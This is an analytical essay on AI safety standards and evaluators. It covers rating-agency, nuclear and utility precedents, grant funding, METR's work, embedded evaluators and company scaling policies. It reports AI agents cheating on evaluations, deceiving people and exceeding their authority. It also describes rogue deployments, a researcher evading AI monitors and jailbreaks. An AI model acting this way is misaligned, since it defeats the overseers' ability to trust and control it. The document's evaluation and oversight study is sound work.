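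By then the borrowers were also paying for the ratings. Lashinsky (2007), in *Credit agencies still have questions to answer*, pointed out during the mortgage crisis that the agencies' fee depended on the sale of the debt, so an agency that scared off buyers lost money. According to the Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business*, borrowers made the agencies compete with each other and chose those with lower standards.

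Lawyers and economists still disagree about why ratings of mortgage securities failed. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) describes two camps, one that blames borrowers paying for their own ratings and one that blames regulations that protected a few agencies from competition. Coffee sided with the first. The main objection to his view is that companies had also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds since the early 1970s without a comparable disaster. That is possibly because there are many corporate borrowers and no single one matters much to a rater, while a few investment banks arranged a large share of the mortgage deals and could take them elsewhere. Mortgage securities were also newer and harder to judge. AI evaluation resembles the mortgage business on both points, since a handful of developers build the most powerful systems and nobody is sure how to test them. Donor funding removes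 this particular conflict of interest.

The raters also misjudged the chance that many loans would default together. Suppose a security is made from 100 mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and its holders lose money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, this happens less than once in ten million. Now suppose that house prices slump one time in ten, and that each mortgage has a 32 per cent chance of default in a slump and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. The average is still 5 per cent, but the holders now lose money about one time in ten. A rater who assessed every mortgage correctly could still underestimate the security's risk by a factor of a million. An evaluator of AI systems faces a similar problem, because thousands of copies of one system share the same flaws and may all fail in the same situation.

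Banks, insurers and pension funds were meant to be cautious investors, and the law steered them towards highly rated bonds, so the raters' mistakes reached all of them. This strengthens one argument for a pause, that legislators might copy a poor test into law. A developer can ignore a test it knows is bad until it becomes law, when it may be the only test regulators look at.

### Nuclear power

The public list includes a study of nuclear safety standards. The US government regulated reactors before the industry set up its own inspectors, which is the reverse of the order Karnofsky hoped for in AI.

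The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in 1975. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The damage was relatively minor by most estimates, but according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, the accident led to major efforts to tighten regulation. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reports that the NRC put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones and frustrated operators by holding them to stricter standards.

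Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, credits the nuclear industry with creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations without a government order. The plants pay for it, and its teams of experienced operators inspect them. Membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant that refused to join would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Plant operators cared about one another's safety because of the Price-Anderson Act. As Reddy explains in a newsletter essay on insurance for AI, the act makes each operator buy as much private insurance as it can get. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute. If 100 reactors shared a $5 billion bill, each owner would pay $50 million for a mistake at someone else's plant, so owners would much rather have inspectors find the mistake first.

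AI companies have no such arrangement, and a careless rival's accident might even win them customers. A law that made them share the cost of one another's accidents would give them a reason to inspect one another, and it would not require legislators to understand the technology. Like the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute wanted, it would not cover damage greater than the companies could pay for. It would also be difficult to apply to a stolen copy of a system. RAND's comparison of AI with four earlier technologies, including nuclear power, noted that physical and non-physical things pose different governance challenges.

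A regulator with legal authority can also lose its independence. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, White House orders in 2025 put the NRC's rule-making under the supervision of the president's budget office and required the agency to license reactors faster.

### Power lines in California

The most detailed parallel with AI may be the rules on electricity companies whose equipment starts wildfires. *Case study: Safety standards on California utilities to prevent wildfires* (Joseph, 2023), written for Karnofsky's call, took about 65 hours of research, interviews and writing. Three companies supply most of California, and the wildfire risk from their power lines has risen quickly. Nobody can eliminate that risk, and for years nobody knew how much each precaution cost or how well it worked.

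California now offers a safety certificate to companies that have an approved yearly fire prevention plan, an assessment of their safety culture, and executive pay tied to safety. A company without a certificate may find it harder to draw on a state fund after a fire, which makes borrowing more expensive. A specialised state agency judges the plans and sends out inspectors.

The standards took roughly five to ten years or more after the danger was clear to have a real effect on all the companies. Regulators generally did not make a company's rules much stricter until that company had caused a disaster, and some fires that look like warnings in hindsight changed little. After the legislature demanded tougher regulation, especially from 2017, the regulators needed several more years to build expertise. In the first year or two, they approved plans with serious deficiencies on condition that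 the companies improve.

One encouraging example is San Diego Gas and Electric. After it caused a devastating fire in 2007 and residents sued it, the company voluntarily adopted many precautions and supported regulation much more than the other companies did. Its practices appear to have influenced the later rules for all of them, and regulators still cite what one company does when they judge another's plan. This is close to the route Karnofsky described, except that it began with a disaster and a lawsuit.

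The experts Joseph interviewed thought that concern for the public had some influence on the companies, but that profit predicted most of their decisions. The prospect of paying victims affected their behaviour much more than penalties did, and the regulator rarely penalised companies that failed to follow their plans. Joseph warned that the agency that issues the certificates may hesitate to refuse one, because a company in financial trouble might have to charge more for electricity. He pointed out that governments could come to depend on AI companies in the same way.

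In 2025, a small group of regulatory, utility and safety experts met because they were still frustrated with the system's pace, cost and results, according to Gridworks' *Ending Catastrophic Wildfire Together*.

### When nobody knows how to verify safety

One reader of the call saw a problem with nearly all of Karnofsky's examples. People in most industries more or less agree on what counts as safe, but nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* compares this to estimating a reactor's risk without understanding nuclear physics.

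A member of the European committee writing standards for the European Union's AI Act replied that the experts did not have to agree on a method. If they cannot agree on any evidence that would show a system to be safe, the standard contains no way for that system to comply, and where the law requires compliance, the company cannot sell it. The Act offers some other routes to the market, but the committee member said that none avoids expert scrutiny. The developer therefore bears the consequences of ignorance, as it would have under Karnofsky's pledge of February 2023.

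The reply is convincing for a new product that people can do without, as long as the law is already in force. A company that cannot comply with a voluntary standard can withdraw from it. California had laws and a regulator but still approved fire plans with serious deficiencies, and its need for electricity may make it hard to refuse a company a certificate. A regulator may likewise approve an unproven AI system if the alternative is switching off something that hospitals rely on. A rule on sales in Europe also does not stop a company from training a system elsewhere and using it privately.

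Some industries ask companies for evidence instead of relying on a simple checklist. California does something like this with its yearly plans. Nuclear power and aviation go further with the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI. A developer might argue that its system cannot copy itself to other computers, and support this with tests in which skilled people tried to make it do so. A reviewer would then ask how hard those people had tried and whether the system might have been hiding its ability.

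Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break the accident down into a chain of failures and estimate the chance of each. If a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. A 1975 reactor safety study used this method and, according to *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, reportedly predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed.

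How much the method helped is still disputed. *Book Review*, a review of a history of nuclear risk, accepted that plants had become safer and more efficient as the assessments improved, but said that operators' growing experience and better technology might also explain this. AI developers have neither the long record of operation nor a list of parts with known failure rates. They can still write a safety case for a system too weak to do much harm by showing that it fails at dangerous tasks. For a system that can do those tasks, they would need evidence that it will not, and there is no agreement yet on what that evidence should be.

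## Grants for evaluators and benchmarks

Karnofsky's example standard could work only if someone could test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and in early 2023 only a few small teams were trying to do this. Donors have since put tens of millions of dollars into such testing. Open Philanthropy paid for several of the tests, but the largest sums went to the evaluator METR, which does not name Open Philanthropy among its donors.

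### What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy's public grant entries usually give the recipient, the sum and a sentence or two about the purpose. They place each grant in a broad programme, such as potential risks from advanced AI, and do not separate alignment research from testing or policy. Anyone who wants to compare Karnofsky's kinds of work has to sort the grants by their descriptions. Sorting 13 of them gives this:

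| Kind of work | Recipients | Sum | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment Research Center (two grants), Adam Jermyn | $1.53 million | The description mentions research on aligning AI systems |
| Evaluation | Forecasting Research Institute (two), ETH Zürich | $0.61 million | The money pays people to define, build or forecast tests |
| Policy | GovAI, Safe AI Forum (two), Foundation for American Innovation | $4.09 million | The recipient works on AI policy |
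| Training | MATS (two), ARENA | $4.42 million | The programme teaches people to do alignment research |
| Information security | None | – | No description mentions protecting AI systems from theft |

These 13 grants are examples, not a complete list, so they cannot show what share of the AI funding went to testing. Together they come to about $10.7 million, while Open Philanthropy gave away more than $750 million across all causes in 2023 alone.

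The evaluation grants are small and specific. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* includes $358,850 for the Forecasting Research Institute to define tests for "tripwire" capabilities, which should make a developer stop or add protections, and to forecast the results. Open Philanthropy also gave the institute $125,000 for a three-month project on similar "red-line" tests. It gave ETH Zürich $130,000 for a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for repeated use) that measures whether AI agents can design attacks that beat published defences.

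The other rows are less clear-cut. Some grants are for general support, which the recipient may spend on anything it does, and others go through different programmes. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, a copy of the funder's record, lists a training grant of about $1 million under building up the field, so a total for the AI programme alone would miss it. The same may apply to two grants to MATS totalling $3.4 million, since Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn independent AI alignment research* describes the programme they support as educational. The empty row for information security is weak evidence that no money went to it, because Open Philanthropy also gave the think tank RAND $2.5 million to spend at its president's discretion, which can pay for almost any kind of work.

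The dates are more useful for judging whether the money followed Karnofsky's essays. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support*, Open Philanthropy gave the centre $265,000 in March 2022, before he had published any of them. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records another $1.25 million over two years, granted after the nearcasts but a month before he described how danger tests could lead to treaties. Both grants were for alignment research, with no mention of standards or tests. They may still have helped pay for the first tests, because the team that examined GPT-4 worked inside the centre.

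The evaluation grants look like a response to the strategy. Open Philanthropy cited Karnofsky's list of tripwire capabilities when it invited proposals for better tests in 2025, and the word "tripwire" comes from the later stage of his work on standards.

### From ARC Evals to METR

ARC Evals left the Alignment Research Center, became an independent nonprofit in December 2023, and took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Tallinn had given it $1.85 million, one of its early gifts.

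METR's first really large sum came from donors who mostly fund other causes. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at the conference organisation TED, whose members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to develop tests that would warn of dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million was for METR's own work. That was more than nine times Tallinn's gift and 11 times the two grants Open Philanthropy had made to the Alignment Research Center combined.

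Tallinn continued to give on a smaller scale. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $120,000 from him in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, plus $428,000 in matching pledges. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, four times its share of Canary.

METR names more than a dozen donors on its website, including Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. The list doesn't include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so they may have given something. Even if they did, METR, the main evaluator in Karnofsky's plan, grew mostly on money that other people raised.

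The case for giving METR so much money rests largely on the salaries it has to pay. Its founder, Beth Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, where pay was rising steeply. A commenter replied that the Audacious grant showed METR could raise money from mainstream philanthropists, and that individual effective altruist donors might therefore do more good elsewhere. The $71 million has made that argument stronger.

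METR's rules on money from AI companies have become stricter. Barnes wrote that METR had not taken payment from the leading companies for evaluations but was open to donations from their employees, as long as these made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. By November 2026, METR refused any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. It has a small paid contract with the European Union's AI Office.

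These rules avoid the arrangement that discredited the bond raters, whose fees came from the borrowers they rated. Not every organisation that tests AI systems has gone as far. In *Support us*, the research group Epoch AI lists xAI as a client for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Because Epoch discloses these clients, readers can take them into account.

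METR takes no pay for its risk assessments, but it still depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for free access to their systems. Although a company that disliked a report could not cut METR's income, it could stop cooperating, which would leave METR with much less to report to its donors.

METR began by testing single models, including GPT-4 and o1-preview. It later published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 that September. It has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. In early 2026 it carried out a broader assessment of how four companies used AI systems internally.

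Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

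One part of the assessment tested the companies' monitoring. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI system, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost at once. An AI system's written reasoning is equivalent to those notes, so the result is reassuring only while systems must write down their plans and developers read them. METR found that the best models still relied on such reasoning for hard tasks.

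### Two calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy did more for testing through open calls than through grants to any one evaluator. In its first call, in November 2023, it sought benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In a second call, in early 2025, it sought better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

The second call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, contains the clearest statement of why a funder with Karnofsky's strategy would pay for tests. Experts disagreed widely about what AI systems would soon be able to do. In a 2023 survey, the median machine-learning researcher expected AI to be able to do every task by 2048 but every occupation only by 2120, though the two questions are very similar. Governments can hardly wait for experts to agree, but they can ask developers for "if-then commitments", promises to take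 a specific step if a system shows a specific ability. Karnofsky had argued that responsible scaling policies, which take this form, could win support from people who disagreed about the danger. These commitments work only if somebody can tell when a system has the ability.

Open Philanthropy doubted that anyone could. It named three problems:

- **The tests were too easy or measured the wrong thing.** Most could at best rule a danger out, because a system that failed was probably too weak to cause harm. A system that passed might be dangerous or might not be. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could rule a danger in.
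- **Nobody understood how abilities grow.** Developers can improve a finished system with better tools, instructions or extra training, and evaluators could not predict by how much.
- **Outsiders had too little access.** They had limited time with a system before its release, and tighter security would make access harder to get.

Applicants for benchmark grants had to show that their tasks matched a plausible route to catastrophe. The call for proposals listed the automation of AI research, attacks on computer systems, rapid adaptation to hostile surroundings, and abilities that help a system escape human oversight. The tasks should be hard enough to challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. A high score should also indicate real competence in the area of concern. If the concern was hacking, a test of general programming would not be enough, and a good test should focus on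 the steps that hold real attackers back.

A benchmark for a dangerous ability gives developers something to train towards. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for guidance on how to publish results without turning dangerous abilities into targets. Such guidance does not remove the problem, but a developer that wants to automate AI research already has strong commercial reasons to measure its progress.

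By early 2025, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes had used two of the benchmarks the first call helped to fund, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. LAB-Bench covers laboratory biology, such as designing experimental protocols, and Cybench consists of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days. Their use in these tests was about as direct a success as a funder hoping to supply governments with tests could expect within 18 months.

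The benchmarks quickly became inadequate. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench did not test whether a system could discover a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, the skill that would matter most in a catastrophic attack. Open Philanthropy concluded in 2025 that it urgently needed harder tests.

Open Philanthropy promised substantial funding for ambitious proposals but did not state a total, so the size of the two calls cannot be compared with the sums METR raised. The second call closed on 14 April 2025. Open Philanthropy told later applicants with ideas for evaluations to use its general call on AI governance and policy, where they would compete with policy proposals. Technical safety research had a separate call.

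Coefficient Giving's grant headings also changed when it was renamed in November 2025. Longterm Wiki lists its AI grants, including the old ones, under "Navigating Transformative AI", and keeps training under a separate heading. The funder's grant areas include alignment research, training and governance, which covers evaluation. In 2025 it concentrated on agents because it thought they might pursue aims of their own, automate dangerous research, or speed up AI development until nobody could manage it safely.

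### How well the tests hold up

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and estimates the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons are easy to compare across models, and OpenAI included the measure in the outside testing of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

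In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough. In a simplified example, the longest tasks take 16 hours, and a system's odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles. If the system completes 16 of 20 tasks of that length, its odds are 4 to 1, so its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, is four times 16 hours, or 64 hours. With 18 successes the horizon is 144 hours. A 19th success more than doubles it to 304 hours, although the system has never attempted a task longer than 16 hours.

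Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR's June 2026 time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the system had cheated. Either choice is defensible. Counting those runs as failures may hide what the system could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it never did. A company that had promised to stop at a horizon of, say, 100 hours could claim to be well below the limit while its critics said it had passed it.

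METR's cross-company assessment found that agents had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way in a number of the long-task runs that looked successful. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish or seem to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had done this to gain lasting power. Karnofsky had feared that a system might hide its abilities from testers, but these agents did nearly the opposite, making themselves look more capable than they were.

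Evaluators could make the time horizon a useful measure again with longer tasks, which Open Philanthropy had asked for, but these are expensive. Timing one expert on each of 20 tasks that take 200 hours each requires 4,000 hours of work, or $400,000 at $100 an hour, before anyone tests an AI system. This is more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave ETH Zürich for its benchmark. The tasks may also be out of date within a year or two.

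Poor preparation can also make a system look weaker than it is. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning it, and later research cited by Open Philanthropy found that fine-tuning raised GPT-4's score by 26 percentage points. METR also got much better results from o1 after changing the software around it. Evaluators need time to make such improvements. In 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

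Evaluators also have to review records of what AI systems did, and there are now too many for people to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days in all to investigate on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

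### Evaluators inside the companies

For years most outside testing was informal. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had piloted some procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal agreements or guaranteed access. It didn't want people to assume it was overseeing the industry. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* criticised the companies for sharing so little. A passage from Google, added as a correction, described testers who had several weeks with an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They could turn down its safety filters but had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send it questions and read the answers but not examine its inner workings.

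OpenAI gave a more favourable account in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), writing that it had given METR, Apollo Research and others early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. This is compatible with METR's complaint, since a tester can get an early version and still have too little time to study it.

By then evaluators were arguing that tests just before release came too late, even when evaluators had plenty of time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A system may do damage inside the company long before customers see it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. And a system may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo added that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier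 in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

METR's assessment of the four companies had already shown that they would give more access if asked. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked them for giving it more direct access to unpublished information and more editorial independence than previous evaluators had. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and later that month the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

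Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before findings are published. This is a normal rule for security flaws, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a company has been careless, because the delay then protects only the company.

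NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible. Its agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It may redact narrowly defined passages, but METR may publicly disagree with a redaction.

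Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some information would help malicious people or competitors. An evaluator can see the evidence and tell the public what follows from it. The public has to trust the evaluator's judgement, so the choice of evaluator is very important.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The two companies' evaluators have very different amounts of freedom:

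| Company | Evaluator | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Access like an employee's; publishes without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of a chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its business Faculty | Model evaluations and simulated attacks | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
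| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models and staff that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

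OpenAI's terms fall well short of treating evaluators like employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any real conversation. These criticisms come from an NPR story carried in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A broader standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, already existed. It covers evaluators' independence, access and openness, and METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress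 report* (2025).

The limits on interviews matter because employees often know which tests a company skipped but may be afraid to tell anyone. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw them will be less willing to talk.

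Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted these terms at length and judged that OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible evaluators but had not kept Altman's promise. That verdict seems fair. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, was harsher and argued that an investigation is not independent if the company decides much of what the investigators see.

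Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But it directly pays Accenture, which it chose as an evaluator, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

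Donors can keep METR out of such arrangements, but they cannot make a company choose METR. A developer that can choose among several evaluators can pick the one that asks for less, as investment banks could with rating agencies. Some results have still come out under the new arrangements. In October 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new weaknesses. METR has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Apollo's four months run into 2027.

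Deep access also makes an evaluator a target for theft. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models earlier that year and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Attackers who cannot break into an AI company might try its evaluator instead, and the company can fairly cite this risk as a reason to share less.

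Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had asked for ways around this conflict. One was a cryptographic proof that a particular model achieved a particular score on a test. The developer would not have to hand over the model, and the evaluator might not have to reveal the test. Open Philanthropy thought such methods would need significant breakthroughs before they could work on the largest models.

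## Whether companies adopted and kept the standards

Karnofsky expected pledges by a few leading companies to spread to the rest of the industry, and he stopped running Open Philanthropy to help write them. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that some AI companies were already very interested in regulating themselves through safety standards. He wanted to help the Alignment Research Center and others produce standards strict enough to protect the public and practical enough for the major companies to sign. He planned to be away for about three months, possibly longer, but he was still doing this work when he left Open Philanthropy's staff in April 2024.

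### Karnofsky's stake in the companies

Karnofsky's wife was the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and owned shares in both companies. One reader of his announcement objected that AI companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mainly to look helpful, so that governments would leave them alone. The reader also objected that a person with a conflict of interest can make biased decisions without noticing it.

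Karnofsky replied a month later, but only to the second objection. His wife had pledged 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and none of her OpenAI shares. He regularly began meetings by mentioning the conflict. He thought he might end up only advising on standards, with no formal powers, or decide that he could not work on them at all. He also pointed out that many AI company employees would help write the standards and had a more direct conflict than he did. He did not address the worry about preventing legislation until October, in "We're Not Ready", where he judged the risk to be low.

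Karnofsky gave up his post at Open Philanthropy partly because of his conflict of interest, but kept his seat on its board. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and did not want people to be confused about his influence over it, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. A reader thought the conflict would be more alarming if he was influencing national policy, and guessed that he might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky answered that the shares in the company were his wife's to sell and carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial even if she sold them. He added that almost everything he advocated would lower their value, if it had any effect.

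Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him that July, Wiblin put the family's stake in the company in the tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about this stake legitimate and said that people should not simply trust him. Anthropic has since raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, which makes 0.01% of the company worth $96.5 million.

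He advised readers to judge his arguments on their merits. This works less well for a company's safety policy than for an essay that gives the whole argument, because outsiders cannot see most of the evidence behind the policy.

### How far the pledges spread

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies by the next summit, in France in February 2025. When the Carnegie Endowment published Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* in September 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released relatively detailed frameworks.

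METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published policies as of December 2025. The newcomers included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20 by then, so at least eight had still not published a policy that METR counted, ten months after the original deadline.

This is a lot of adoption in little over two years, and it supports the first half of Karnofsky's forecast. He expected the pressure to come from employees and investors, who would be put off by companies without a pledge, but it does not seem to have come from them. Most of the policies appeared after governments had brought the companies together and asked them to sign, and there is little evidence that any company lost staff, customers or investors because it had no policy.

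In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that a reputation for responsibility helped Anthropic to hire, which put pressure on its competitors. But he also thought that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would be delighted, because they could more easily attract people who wanted to work at the frontier. On this view, a company can gain from being careful only while it keeps up with the others. A company that kept its pledge to hold back a dangerous system, which was the important part of the standard, would lose that advantage.

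He also returned to his comparison with food companies' pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. He guessed that companies had kept about half of those pledges, perhaps more, and that those that fell short had faced further protests. He thought this worked only because the changes were cheap for the companies.

### What the companies promised

METR compared the contents of the 12 policies. Its counts show that companies agreed most readily to the things that restricted them least:

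| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released systems | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for changing the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
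| Tests meant to draw out a system's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Only six companies had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Karnofsky's example standard in the playbook covered both and treated self-replication as the sign of danger. METR listed the main threats in each company's policy, and only the list for the start-up Magic named self-replication. Most of the others focused on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Cohere's list had more ordinary harms, such as malware and discrimination.

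The wording also varies. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a system reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. OpenAI defined two thresholds. It would not release a system at the "High" level without adequate safeguards, and it also required safeguards during development at the "Critical" level. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

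Even the firmest promises had exceptions. METR advised in 2023 that a company might keep going if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic put an exception in a footnote. The first version applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The much broader second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

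### The safeguards Anthropic did build

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that its newest model would give little help to a novice trying to make chemical or biological weapons. This is the best evidence that a published standard can change what a company does.

The main difficulty was stopping "jailbreaks", in which users trick a model into giving help that its developer has forbidden. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate AI programs that scan questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. The company then had to make the classifiers run cheaply for every customer, handle complaints about false alarms, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade the companies that resell its models to use the classifiers too. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy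 v3*, argued that busy people in many departments would not have done all this without a public commitment, but he was less certain that it had been worth the effort.

One critic doubted that the classifiers achieved much, and estimated that someone could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of work. The critic argued that anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon would spend far longer on the rest of the project, but said they had thought about the question for only about five hours.

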